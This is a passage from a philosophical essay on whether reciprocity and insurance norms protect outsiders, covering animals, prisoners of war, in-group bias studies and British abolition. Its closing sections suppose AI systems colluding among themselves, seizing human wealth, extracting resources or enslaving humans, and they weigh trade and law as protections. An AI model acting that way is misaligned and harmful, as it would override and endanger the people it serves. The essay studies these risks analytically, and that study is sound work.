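Carruthers next considers whether the feelings of animal lovers could justify protecting animals. A city may forbid an owner to deface a beautiful old building because other people care about it, and it might forbid him to beat his dog in the street for the same reason. But this would protect animals only where someone is likely to see them. People who object to factory farms could be told not to think about them, and torturing a cat at home would be acceptable if nobody found out. Carruthers tests this with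 Astrid, an astronaut who has left the solar system for good with a cat and the *Mona Lisa*, which she legally owns. Out of boredom, she uses both as dartboards. Carruthers is prepared to say that she does nothing wrong to the painting, but he thinks it is surely wrong to throw darts at the cat, even though no one will ever know about either.

People may also forbid cruelty to animals because they are afraid of cruel people. David Richards relies on this when he excludes animals from his imagined contract. He says the parties would understand that someone cruel to animals is prone to be cruel to persons. This would make cruelty laws a kind of insurance after all, since anyone might be the sadist's next victim. This explanation fits the history quite well. Britain's first national law against cruelty to animals, passed in 1822, protected horses, cattle and sheep, which people often saw drivers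 beating in the street, and Parliament added dogs only in 1835. The explanation also fits the exemptions for farming. Barry observes that most of the suffering people inflict on animals today is incidental to "the pursuit of profit or publication", and that someone who works in a broiler house need not be a sadist. A rule meant to identify dangerous people would not stop him, so it would not protect the chickens.

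None of these explanations is complete, but they can work together. *Much Ado About Nothing?* (Garner, 2012) describes the philosopher Andrew Cohen's proposal that animals gain moral standing when enough people refuse to cooperate with anyone who denies it to them. This suggests why a group might use the threat of exclusion to protect outsiders, which insurance alone could not explain. Sympathy gives some members a reason to demand the protection, and the others go along because they need those members' help. Cohen accepts that the protection then depends on how many people insist on it, and for which animals. Garner thinks this makes the protection too uncertain to be an adequate basis for what animals are owed. The proposal still describes fairly well how people treat dogs and pigs.

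### Animals in the original position

Whether people *should* protect animals is a separate question, and philosophers who use imagined role reversal disagree about it. Rawls treated a capacity for a sense of justice as enough for equal justice and avoided claiming that it was necessary, though he added that "it does seem" that we don't owe strict justice to creatures without it. He had no doubt that cruelty to animals is wrong and that destroying a whole species can be a great evil. But he thought these duties of compassion were outside his theory, and that he could not extend the contract to include them "in a natural way".

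Barry sees no obstacle in principle to including animals. One need only add representatives of every creature that can feel, and hide from all the parties which species they belong to. He admits that it is "a little bizarre" to imagine the negotiations aboard Noah's Ark, but thinks it hardly more far-fetched than Richards's meeting of everyone who will ever live. The parties would not need to decide exactly how a cat's suffering compares with a person's. Barry agrees with Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation*, that giving almost any weight to animals' interests would be enough to condemn much of what people do to them.

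Barry doubted, though, that the exercise would teach us much, and he later used a different kind of contract. As Garner explains, the parties in Barry's later theory know who they are and look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The parties therefore know they are human, and animals again depend on what humans want for them. An animal lover can ask for rules against factory farming, but only as something he happens to value, and a farmer whose income depends on it can refuse. Barry came to doubt that one could speak of justice "outside the context of relations between human beings".

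Mark Rowlands argues in *Animal Rights* that Rawls's own principles require the parties behind the veil of ignorance not to know whether they are human or rational. He starts from the idea that people are not entitled to benefits that come from a property they did nothing to earn. Most people accept this about being born rich or white. Rawls extended it to natural talents, such as a high IQ, so the veil hides them too. But nobody earned being human or rational either. If the veil is meant to keep unearned advantages from influencing the rules, it should hide these as well.

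Rowlands also attacks the usual argument against including animals, that only rational beings can draw up a contract, so the contract protects only rational beings. This doesn't follow, because people can write rules that protect others. He thinks it seems to follow only if one assumes, with Hobbes, that the contract binds each person because each benefits from it. If the contract is instead a way of finding out what is right, there is no reason it should protect only those who draw it up. Binmore's insurance norms, like Hobbes's contract, bind people because each benefits, so Rowlands's argument can't extend them to animals. Svolba (2016), in *Is there a Rawlsian Argument for Animal Rights?*, objects that Rowlands depends on a non-standard interpretation of the veil.

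Carruthers gives the fullest reply to proposals of this kind. He concedes that people could set aside the knowledge that they are human, or even rational, just as they can set aside the knowledge of their sex. But he objects that doing so would make the contract pointless. He says that, on Rawls's view, human beings construct morality so that they can live together. On Carruthers's own view, people have an innate wish to justify themselves to others in terms the others could freely accept, because this wish helped their ancestors survive. He thinks that if the parties must legislate for every species, we no longer understand where moral ideas come from or why anyone should care about them.

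He also objects that appointing someone to speak for animals is arbitrary, because its only purpose is to get the answer one wants. And if animals may have representatives, he sees no good reason to deny them to plants, mountains and old buildings.

The objection about mountains seems the weakest. A party who might turn out to be a mountain has no reason to ask for a rule against quarrying, since nothing can hurt a mountain. The veil therefore excludes mountains without any special provision, but it does not exclude hens, because they can be hurt.

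The charge of arbitrariness is stronger against Barry than against Rowlands, who tries to derive the change from a principle that Rawls accepts. But the principle is controversial even when applied only to humans. Someone who thinks that people may keep what their undeserved talents bring them will not be persuaded by the argument that people did nothing to deserve their species either.

The main disagreement is about what the contract is for. Carruthers may well be right about how the wish to justify ourselves began, but this doesn't settle how far we may extend it. Binmore's theory already allows a habit that began in one setting to continue in another. Carruthers would answer that the wish is more than a habit. In his view it makes up our whole idea of morality, so there is no moral standpoint from which to say that we ought to extend it to beings who can't accept or reject a justification.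 But many people seem to have another standpoint, since they think throwing darts at Astrid's cat is wrong because of what it does to the cat. Carruthers grants that this is the common-sense view and that his theory has yet to account for it.

Carruthers also has to explain why babies and people with severe dementia are protected when animals are not, since none of them are rational agents. One answer he considers is that people protect the senile as insurance against becoming senile themselves. He rejects this partly because some people would rather be killed quickly than live in that condition, and partly because he doubts that the senile patient would still be the same person. That doubt matters less for explaining behaviour, because people who save for their own nursing care regard the future patient as themselves, whether or not they are right.

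He relies instead on a practical argument. No sharp line separates a baby from an adult, or a forgetful old man from a senile one, so a rule that protected only rational agents would encourage people to draw further lines and exclude those they disliked. The line between humans and animals is sharp, so leaving animals out creates no such danger. As in the insurance pool, humans who can't reciprocate are safer because they resemble those who can. This may be a good reason to protect babies, but it has no bearing on how much a pig suffers.

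A rough calculation shows how far imagined reversal can go beyond insurance. Suppose someone behind the veil has an equal chance of being any of the world's roughly 8 billion people or any of the 23 billion land animals on factory farms. He has about a 74 percent chance of being an animal. If he wants the best outcome on average, he will reject any way of farming that harms each animal by more than about a third of what each person gains from it. Rawls's parties focus on the worst position they might end up in, rather than the average, so they would probably be even stricter about the life of a caged hen.

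When the farmer stops pretending, his chance of being a hen is zero again. He may still think the rule he chose was fair, but he needs some other motive to keep it, such as a wish to act fairly or pity for the hens. Some people do have such motives. Barry says he knew several philosophers who became vegetarians because of *Animal Liberation*, which describes in detail how farms and laboratories treat animals. Reading it did not make them any more likely to become animals, so they did not change their minds to protect themselves.

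## Indifference to outgroups as a test of the explanation

Human outgroups are a harder case for premise 3 than animals. Their members can usually fight, trade and keep agreements, and they suffer from hunger, illness and captivity much as insiders do. Whether an insider could "become" one of them depends on how their position is described. A German soldier in 1941 could not become a Russian, but he could become a prisoner of war, and about three million Germans eventually became prisoners of the Soviet Union. If the limits of insurance explain how people treat outgroups, we would expect insiders to protect outsiders in positions that insiders expect to enter themselves, and to neglect outsiders in other positions.

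### Prisoners and the chance of capture

Any soldier may become a captive, and nobody knows in advance who will. Both sides therefore gain from a rule that spares captives, even if they agree about nothing else.

Medieval knights had a rule of this kind. A knight who surrendered could usually expect his captor to spare him and ransom him. After the English captured King John II of France at Poitiers in 1356, they set his ransom at three million gold écus. Archers and foot soldiers had much less protection, and their captors often killed them. This fits premise 2, because a knight might be captured but would never be a common archer, so a rule that spared only knights was enough to protect him. But profit also explains the pattern, since an archer's family had no money for a ransom.

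At Courtrai in 1302, Flemish townsmen defeated a French army and killed hundreds of knights whom they could have ransomed for a large profit. The townsmen had little reason to think that French knights would spare them in return. The killings therefore fit the insurance explanation better than the profit explanation, although the townsmen may also have feared that stopping to take prisoners might lose them the battle. The protection had limits even among knights. At Agincourt in 1415, Henry V ordered his men to kill their French prisoners when he feared a fresh attack.

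Modern states have further reasons to spare captives. Morrow (2001), in *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties*, points out that conscripts serve more willingly if they think their government will protect them as far as it can. Rumours about the treatment of prisoners also spread quickly through armies, and soldiers who expect the enemy to mistreat them fight on instead of surrendering. Since neither side can see into the other's camps, the treaties let neutral states and the Red Cross inspect them. The belligerents enforce the treaties themselves, sometimes by retaliating in kind. When the Germans found that Canadian soldiers had tied the hands of German prisoners during the Dieppe raid of 1942, they tied the hands of Commonwealth prisoners, and the British retaliated against German ones.

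Morrow's figures for the Second World War show how widely the results varied.

| Prisoners | Captor | Share who died in custody |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | Germany | About 60% |
| American and Commonwealth | Japan | 27% |
| German | Soviet Union | 15–33% |
| American and Commonwealth | Germany | 4% |
| German | United States and Commonwealth | Under 1% |

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, in *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War*, estimates that 3.3 million of the 5.7 million Soviet soldiers in German captivity died, or about 57 percent. Of 231,000 British and American prisoners, about 8,300 died, or 3.6 percent.

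The same army held both Soviet and British prisoners, and its own soldiers risked capture by either enemy. If a real chance of ending up in a position were enough to protect the people in it, the Soviet prisoners should have fared about as well as the British ones.

The Soviet Union had not signed the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners, but it offered to follow the older Hague rules on prisoners if Germany did the same, and Hitler refused. This weakens one possible defense of the insurance explanation, that Germany had no bargain with the Soviet Union. Hitler may have doubted the offer, though. In August 1941 Stalin declared that Soviet soldiers who surrendered were traitors, which suggested that he cared little about their welfare.

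A better reply is that the German leaders expected to win quickly. In the two-party calculation, suppose that both sides have a 20 percent chance of needing mercy in each period, and that mercy still costs 2 and is worth 10. Each side then spares the other's men only if it values a payoff in the next period at more than about 56 percent of the same payoff today. A government that expects the war to be over by then will value the later payoff at much less. Morrow's own model of war similarly implies that a side is most tempted to break an agreement when it is on the verge of victory.

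Confidence in victory can explain why the German leaders felt free to let prisoners die, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to. In September 1941 the office of Admiral Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, protested in a memorandum that all armies considered it contrary to military tradition to kill or injure helpless people. Field Marshal Keitel, the chief of the armed forces' high command, wrote on it that these objections came from the idea of chivalrous warfare. According to the Nuremberg judgment, reproduced in part on the history website PHDN, he added that this was "the destruction of an ideology" and that he therefore supported the measures. Keitel was rejecting the description "captured soldier", which applied equally to Germans and Russians, in favour of one that no German could fit.

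Historians still disagree about how many of the prisoners' deaths were due to ideology and how many to logistics. The German army captured over three million Soviet soldiers in 1941 with few plans to feed them, and two-thirds were dead by early 1942. But German planners had also intended to feed their army and country with Soviet food, knowing that huge numbers of people would starve, so the shortage was partly a result of their views about whose hunger mattered.

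The people who set the policy were also not the people most at risk. Morrow quotes a German soldier who watched the SS massacre nearly three hundred Russian prisoners. "It was already clear to us that it would have repercussions," he said, meaning for Germans in Russian hands. He understood the insurance argument but had no say in the policy. His commanders may even have benefited from his fear, since a state can mistreat enemy prisoners to make its own men afraid to surrender. Insurance between enemies therefore requires both soldiers who may change places and leaders who want their own soldiers to be safe in captivity.

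The war against Japan departed from reciprocity in the other direction. The United States broadly followed the treaty in treating the few Japanese soldiers it captured, although Japan did not. But on the battlefield, soldiers on both sides often killed men who were trying to surrender.

### When states keep the laws of war

Morrow also examined whether states usually answer good conduct with good conduct in a 2007 statistical study, which he described at length in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009). He and Hyeran Jo graded how each state treated each enemy it fought in every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. The grades covered nine matters, including prisoners, civilians, chemical weapons and bombing from the air. Of the 947 cases they could grade on evidence, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high compliance, 21 percent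 low compliance and 6 percent little or none.

Enemies tended to behave alike. Morrow compared the grades of the two sides in 1,066 cases, counting each pair twice, once from each side. The grades were identical in 580 cases and differed by more than one level in only 76. States also responded 28 to 162 percent more strongly to violations when both had ratified the relevant treaty, depending on the comparison. He found only seven cases in which one side committed frequent major violations and the other chose to keep complying, and all seven concerned the care of the wounded. In most of the other lopsided cases, the better-behaved side lacked the means to retaliate, for instance because it had almost no air force or kept its ships away from enemy merchant ships.

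Two enemies might also behave alike because the war was bitter for both. Morrow allowed for the intensity of the fighting and used a method designed to separate each side's influence on the other, and the two sides' conduct was still linked. His grades cover whole wars, though, so they can't show who retaliated for what.

The results support reciprocity much more clearly than they support the idea that people protect positions they might enter. Morrow ranked eight of the nine matters by how well states complied. Chemical weapons ranked first, prisoners second to last and civilians last. States complied less with the rules on prisoners than with those on churches, monuments and other cultural property, even though any soldier may become a prisoner. Morrow attributes the differences in compliance to how easily individuals can break the rules. A soldier can't use poison gas unless his commanders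 issue it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner or a civilian. Soldiers also have more to gain from killing a dangerous captive than from burning a library, so the comparison between prisoners and cultural property is rough. Still, if the chance of changing places were a strong motive, one would expect prisoners to rank higher.

All these wars were between states, so the data exclude most colonial campaigns. The victims of those campaigns were often outsiders who could neither retaliate nor hope to take many prisoners. The data therefore provide little evidence about the outgroups that both explanations predict people will treat worst.

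The written law has meanwhile become less reciprocal. As Peeler explains in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law*, the states that revised the Geneva Conventions after 1945 removed the clause under which a treaty applied only if every belligerent had joined it. They also removed the right to answer violations with reprisals. On paper, a prisoner's protection no longer depends on how his own side behaves.

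### Expecting help from one's own group

Armies have histories, commanders and weapons, which make it hard to see why one group neglects another. Psychologists have removed most of these factors by creating groups that mean almost nothing. In experiments published in 1971, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues grouped English schoolboys by trivial tastes, such as whether they supposedly preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided money between other boys he knew only by number and group. The boys favoured members of their own group, although they had never dealt with each other as a group and would not do so afterwards.

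The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi thought that people in such experiments behave as though they belonged to an insurance pool. They may treat insiders well out of habit, to protect a reputation they usually need. If so, they should stop favouring insiders when nobody in the group could trace their actions to them. If they simply care more about insiders, what others know should make no difference.

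In *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, Yamagishi and Mifune (2008) tested this with a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In the first condition, both players knew each other's group. In the second, only the person dividing the money knew the other player's group. The results fitted Yamagishi's account, which predicts that favouritism disappears in the second condition.

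The same thing happened in a game where one player moves first and the other replies. *Adaptive foundation of group-based reciprocity* describes an experiment in which 89 participants replied to a partner who had already cooperated fully, so they had no reason to fear being cheated and could no longer influence the partner's choice. They still favoured insiders only when both players knew each other's group. Imagawa and colleagues (2026) report that Jin and Yamagishi found this pattern in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma in 1997. In another dictator game, people whose recipients did not know their group favoured insiders only when the computer desktop displayed a painting of eyes, presumably because they felt watched.

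None of these players could expect anything in return, since they would not meet again. If Yamagishi is right, they were like Binmore's jackdaw, acting out of a habit that makes sense in the setting where it developed.

Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined the results of many such experiments in 2014. They measured favouritism by *d*, the difference between average cooperation with insiders and with outsiders, divided by the standard deviation among individuals. Across all the studies *d* was 0.32, which means that a randomly chosen person dealing with an insider will be more cooperative than a randomly chosen person dealing with an outsider about 59 percent of the time. Favouritism was stronger in games where each player's result depended on what the other did (0.42) than in games such as the dictator game (0.19). It was also stronger when both sides knew each other's group.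 Yamagishi's account predicts both differences, but it has more trouble explaining the 0.19 unless it attributes all of that favouritism to habit, because a dictator has nothing to fear from the recipient.

In 2021 Angelo Romano and colleagues reported a much larger study that is less favourable to him. In it, 18,411 people in 42 nations played a Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners, to a similar degree whether their decisions were public or private. If the bias came from concern for reputation, it should have been stronger when decisions were public. But nationality means more to people than a preference for Klee's paintings, so they may have feelings about compatriots that they don't have about fellow members of a laboratory group.

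Researchers have also found that the bias consists mostly of extra cooperation with insiders rather than worse treatment of outsiders, as one would expect if outsiders were merely outside the pool. However, this finding concerns group membership, not whether one could enter a position. In these games, insiders and outsiders have the same needs, and a participant could easily have ended up in the other group. As with the man who might have been born blind, that possibility does not seem to have made people impartial.

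### Group loyalty without any return

Tajfel instead explained his results with social identity theory, which he developed with John Turner. According to this theory, people base part of their self-respect on the groups they belong to, so they want their own group to compare well with others. Some of the schoolboys gave their own group less than they could have in order to increase its lead over the other group. Members of an insurance pool would have no reason to make that choice, because they want help for themselves and gain nothing from an outsider's loss.

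Yamagishi and his colleagues answered that each boy in Tajfel's experiments would also receive money from the others, and could hope that members of his own group would favour him as he favoured them. When they ran a similar experiment in which participants' payments did not depend on each other, the favouritism disappeared. This is a good reply to the basic result, but it doesn't explain why anyone would give up money to widen the gap between groups. In *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, Pechar and Kranton (2017) reviewed the experiments done since 1970 to see what makes people discriminate more or less. Some of their strongest evidence was for the effect of reminding participants of norms. If such reminders matter, part of what the experiments measure may be people's ideas about how a group member should behave, which both theories could accommodate.

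An evolutionary account goes further by not requiring that individuals get anything back for helping their group. In *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war*, Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated groups whose members could be altruistic or selfish, and tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them ("parochial"). Altruists give something up to help the group, and hostile members lose the benefits of dealing with other groups. Either trait alone is a handicap, but Choi and Bowles found that, because hostile altruists win wars, the two traits could have evolved together in the conditions that early humans probably faced.

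The *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* gives the rules for 20 groups of 26 agents, who all start out selfish and tolerant. A meeting between two groups is hostile with probability 1 − *t*₁*t*₂, where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the shares of tolerant members in each. If it is hostile, the chance of war equals the difference between the groups' shares of hostile altruists. Suppose one group is 60 percent hostile altruists and 40 percent tolerant, while the other is 20 percent hostile altruists and 80 percent tolerant. Then 68 percent of their meetings are hostile and 40 percent of those lead to war, so about 27 percent of all their meetings lead to war. The first group wins 70 percent of these wars and the rest are draws. Hostile altruists on both sides risk death in every war.

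The simulated societies settled into one of two stable states, dominated either by selfish traders or by generous warriors. According to a commentary quoted on MindBlog (2007), war in only 10 to 20 percent of encounters was enough to sustain the warriors. A simulation can only show that human loyalties could have arisen this way. But if they did, insurance cannot account for much of what people do to outgroups. Being outside an insurance pool explains why nobody brings you food, but not why someone would risk his life to burn your village, which is often what needs explaining in the history of outgroups.

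These theories are partly compatible. Choi and Bowles describe how a disposition might have spread, while Yamagishi and Tajfel describe what triggers it in people today. People could also help insiders mainly for the sake of their reputation and attack outsiders mainly out of loyalty. In either case, premise 3 explains at most the indifference, and the German treatment of Soviet prisoners involved more than indifference.

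### The British campaign against the slave trade

The strongest counterexample is a case in which people went to great lengths to protect outsiders. Britain banned its own citizens from the Atlantic slave trade in 1807, then spent sixty years suppressing other countries' slave trading. North African corsairs had once enslaved British sailors, but the Atlantic trade took Africans, and a Sheffield cutler or a Manchester weaver had no real prospect of being enslaved on a sugar plantation. The people on the slave ships also could not retaliate against Britain. In the earlier table of four cases, they belong in the same cell as farmed animals, where both explanations predict neglect.

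Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* estimates that about 5,000 Britons died in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, mostly from disease, and that the campaign cost the country 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 percent of national income between 1975 and 1996. Most of the cost to Britain came from giving up trade rather than from direct spending. When the campaign began, British ships carried about half of the slaves crossing the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar, a share that fell to 15 percent by 1850.

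The supporters knew that abolition would cost them money. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1791 and 1792, some 390,000 people signed petitions, a number equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men.

Sympathy and principle can't fully explain the British campaign against slavery. Kaufmann and Pape point out that most Britons considered slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but hardly anyone acted against it until the 1780s. They attribute the change mainly to Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who provided nearly all the money and organisation. Dissenters believed that Africans were God's children and capable of salvation, and that God punished nations for their sins. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen told readers who wondered why England was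 suffering war and the threat of revolution to look for the cause in Africa and the West Indies.

Fear of divine punishment is a self-interested motive that works like the threat of exclusion from the insurance pool. The British had no chance of needing the same protection, but they thought God was watching and would punish them for mistreating outsiders. This fear does not explain why they thought the slave trade was wrong. They must already have thought so, since they expected God to punish them for it and not for growing wheat.

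Another self-interested reading depends on how one describes the slaves' position. The law barred Dissenters from universities and many offices and made them pay tithes to the Church of England. Kaufmann and Pape write that Dissenters saw themselves as living in "a kind of bondage" and drew a parallel with the slaves. If the slaves are described as "people subject to arbitrary power", Dissenters were already in their position. The Dissenters' opponents, the aristocracy and the established Church, also supported the planters, so attacking slavery was a way of attacking both.

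This may well explain some of the Dissenters' energy, but it fits the later campaign less well. Parliament repealed the main laws that kept Dissenters out of public office in 1828, and the reform of 1832 gave many of them the vote. If they had opposed slavery mainly to protect themselves, they should have lost interest as they became safer. Instead they used their votes to demand emancipation, which Parliament granted in 1833 along with £20 million in compensation for the planters. Some of their grievances remained, so they still had some interest in limiting arbitrary power, but it is hard to see how a naval patrol against the slave trade off West Africa protected their own liberty.

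Politicians had more ordinary motives. In 1807 the conservatives who dominated Parliament could satisfy public opinion by giving way on the slave trade, which threatened them less than electoral reform would have. After 1832 Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate and often held the balance between the parties. Kaufmann and Pape think the campaign would almost certainly have failed without these lucky circumstances. Political interest explains why ministers listened to these voters, but not why the voters cared about slaves. Principle seems to have mattered inside Parliament too. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan found that ideology was the main reason for supporting the naval patrols in votes on whether to end them.

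The slaves had some power within the colonies. In 1832 Thomas Buxton warned the House of Commons that the colonies would face civil war if slavery continued. Fear of revolt may therefore have helped bring about emancipation, but it gave Britain no reason to stop Spanish or Brazilian slave ships.

British generosity also had limits. Until 1846 consumers paid over £5 million a year extra because the duties on sugar favoured produce grown by free labour. Parliament then equalised the duties, which let slave-grown sugar compete on price. Kaufmann and Pape consider the campaign the only clear case of a state sacrificing so much for a moral cause abroad. That rarity gives some support to premise 3, since it suggests people seldom make large sacrifices for outsiders whose position they will never share. The campaign does not contradict premise 2, which denies only that insurance could have been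 the reason for it.

In 1990 the philosopher Allen Buchanan drew a distinction that helps to describe what the abolitionists were doing. Under justice as reciprocity, people owe justice only to those who can contribute to their cooperation or disrupt it. Under subject-centred justice, they owe it to a being because of what that being is like, for example because it has needs and interests. Slaves are an awkward case for reciprocity. If contribution is enough, Britons owed them justice, because they contributed a great deal to British wealth. But in a bargain among self-interested people, someone gains from a contribution only if they can withhold it, and the planters used whips to prevent slaves from withholding their labour.

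Buchanan's distinction concerns what people owe, but people also act on what they believe they owe. The abolitionists' best-known emblem showed a kneeling African in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" The question appeals to what the slave is, rather than to what he could do for the reader or the chance that the reader might one day be enslaved. Many abolitionists had little respect for African cultures and wanted to turn freed slaves into pious, hard-working Christians, so recognising someone as a brother did not mean treating him as an equal. But some abolitionists extended their concern to animals. In 1824 Buxton and William Wilberforce, who had led the fight against the slave trade in Parliament, helped to found the society that became the RSPCA. The cattle at London's Smithfield market were among its first concerns.

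## Whether fairness norms among AI systems would leave humans out

In the cases so far, humans decided whom their norms would protect, but in the argument about AI, humans are the outsiders. AI systems may come to trade with each other, share computing resources and rely on each other's services. Any of them may crash, run out of budget or lose access to something it needs, so they would have a use for mutual insurance. None of them could ever become human (premise 4), so the insurance would give them no reason to protect humans (premise 5), just as a farmer's insurance gives him no reason to protect a pig.

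Suppose two AI systems lend each other computing capacity during outages. Each has an outage on one day in a hundred, lending lowers the lender's payoff by 2, borrowing raises the borrower's by 10, and each system values a payoff tomorrow at 99.9 percent of the same payoff today. By the formula for two parties, the arrangement is worth about 80 to each system, so each will readily give up 2 to keep it going. Suppose a human clinic also has outages just as often but never has capacity to lend. Helping the clinic would lower a system's total payoff by about 20 over time and bring nothing back. The systems could easily bear this loss, but the lending arrangement gives them no reason to help the clinic.

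Hendrycks suggested that AI agents might see humans as most humans see cows, and others have since made similar comparisons with animals. After Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, gave a talk in December 2025 about worlds with many competing AI systems, one reader objected that human cooperation had arisen among people of similar power, and that what humans have done to other species "is not encouraging". Another reader remarked that a wild animal straying into human territory meets people who coordinate so well that they might as well be a single organism. Like Hendrycks's main argument, these comparisons are mostly about power, so they would hold even if AI systems could turn into humans.

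Premise 4 is true of being human, but not of every situation that humans get into. A household and a data centre can both lose electricity, and a person and an AI agent can both fall for a fraud. A rule to help "whoever has lost power" would cover the household too. But households are easy to tell from data centres, so AI systems could narrow the rule to exclude households and lose little. Being able to copy human minds into computers one day would not help either. It would let humans enter the position of AI systems but not the reverse, so humans would be no better placed than infants are with adults.

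AI systems also might not insure each other at all. They may need insurance less than vampire bats, which can die of hunger, because a program that crashes can often restart from a backup. AI systems that work for companies can rely on contracts and courts instead. Millidge points out that AI systems might even merge, which would remove the need for insurance between them. If AI systems have no insurance norms, humans can't be left out of them, but humans might still be at the mercy of systems that don't need them.

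### What humans could offer in exchange

Even if insurance gives AI systems no reason to protect humans, trade might. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) considers an AI far more capable than any human that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it needs zinc, which it can buy or steal from humans. If humans can punish theft, and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI will expect punishment and buy the zinc.

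Thompson then takes away the humans' advantages one at a time. Suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but there are equally strong rivals nearby and humans can move some of their production to a rival's territory. If the AI takes everything, it gets *S* now but only *s* in each later period, because its victims have left. If it takes a moderate amount, they stay and it gets *T* every period. When it values a payoff one period away at a fraction *δ* of the same payoff today, it will hold back if

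*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, if *S* is 10, *s* is 2 and *T* is 5, the AI holds back as long as *δ* is at least 0.625.

The same condition applies if the humans are trapped. People who have lost everything have less reason to produce zinc next year, so a patient AI does better by taxing them than by robbing them. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an interest in his subjects' prosperity because he lives off it.

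In the bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans can then produce just enough to live on and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, so it will pay if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Otherwise it will ignore the humans. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't impose sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

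This reply doesn't refute premise 2, because Thompson's AI spares humans for what they produce and not because it may need to be spared itself. But the reply would make premise 5 much less important, since the lack of protection from insurance matters little if trade protects people well enough.

The model assumes that humans can make something the AI wants. Thompson defends this with the principle of comparative advantage. Even an AI better than humans at everything might leave zinc production to them and use its own capacity for something more valuable. The arrangement benefits the AI only if people produce more than it could get from the land and energy that keep them alive. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules on American farms and in towns fell from over 20 million around 1915 to only about 3 million by 1960, because for most work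 they were no longer worth the cost of their feed.

Being useful doesn't guarantee decent treatment either. Thompson argues that if an AI enslaved humans, its self-interest would be "a shield against gratuitous cruelty", since a patient owner would look after productive slaves. An egg farmer has the same interest in his hens. He feeds them and protects them from foxes, but he also crowds them into cages because that is profitable. Thompson's argument is a reason to think extermination less likely if humans are productive, but a much weaker reason to expect them to live well.

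Agreements among AI systems could also remove one of the protections in the model. Thompson notes that humans may have nowhere to flee if the AIs collude. Systems that regularly help each other and can see whether the others keep their promises are well placed to collude. They could agree not to take in humans who leave a rival, much as employers sometimes agree not to hire each other's workers. Fairness norms among AI systems might therefore leave humans worse off than open competition among those systems would.

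Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. An AI that expects its owners to replace it next year may still be in a hurry, unless it cares about what its successor will achieve. He also briefly discusses an AI that doesn't want anything humans own but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution, and suggests that humans might pay it to stop. Humans seem to have nothing to pay it with, since an AI that accepts payment must want something they have.

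### A legal order that is costly to divide

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects humans and AI systems to live under a common framework of law, property and contract. AI systems would follow it because they need it to deal with each other. A system that robbed humans would be attacking rules that protect its own property, and others might reasonably wonder who would be next. Barnett doesn't think this protection would disappear as humans lose influence. A weaker group is easier to harm, but there is also less to gain from harming it, and few people today see hunter-gatherers, for example, as an obstacle to their plans.

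A rough calculation partly supports him. If humans own 30 percent of all wealth and AI systems own the rest, seizing the humans' share is profitable for the systems unless they expect the upheaval to destroy more than about 43 percent of their own wealth. If humans own 1 percent, that threshold falls to about 1 percent. A small human minority could therefore be fairly safe if robbing it would cause even slight disorder, although robbing a smaller group may also cause less disorder.

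One objection is that people leave wild animals alone in much the same way, yet still destroy their forests. Barnett answers that humans, unlike wild animals, can negotiate, trade and make agreements. People might also use new technology to improve their abilities and so remain part of the economy. This would bring some humans into the group that insures itself, but wouldn't protect those who didn't change. His remaining argument concerns the possibility that an AI will itself meet a stronger one.

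His critics object that AI systems which follow rules only for their own benefit have rules enforced by the strong, who can agree to change them, rather than norms in the ordinary sense. If every AI system would gain from dividing up what humans own, they could all adopt a rule that permits it and still respect each other's property. Genicot and Ray saw the same danger of joint change in insurance groups. On this view, human societies are more stable because most people value following norms in itself and punish those who break them, even when punishing leaves them worse off.

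A good deal of historical evidence supports the critics. In the nineteenth century the United States repeatedly broke its treaties with Indian nations while its courts kept enforcing contracts between citizens. Slavery did not make planters' creditors lose faith in property law, because the law defined slaves as property. Everyone could tell which group a person belonged to, so citizens had little reason to fear the same treatment. Humans and AI systems would be at least as easy to tell apart.

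The law would be harder to divide into separate rules for humans and AI systems if their interests were thoroughly mixed. If humans own shares in companies that AI systems run, and those companies owe each other money, cancelling the humans' claims would disturb many of the systems' own accounts. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for the early years, when people still own a great deal and can fight back. For the later period, he relies partly on the economy growing so large that humans could live comfortably on a small part of it, even after being forced into a bad deal. This is reassuring only if the systems leave them that part. He also expects a rule against killing humans to last because people will take care to make AI systems ethical. If so, the law would protect humans largely because of how people had trained the systems, not because it was hard to divide.

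### Whether competition would preserve human values

Millidge thinks a population of AI systems might develop values similar to human ones, and for the same reasons. Fierce competition shaped human beings, he argues, and it gave them friendship, love and anger at cheats. Groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't, so competition favours whatever holds a group together. He therefore doubts the fear, shared by many writers on AI, that competition among AI systems would eliminate any kindness their makers gave them because kinder systems would lose out to ruthless ones.

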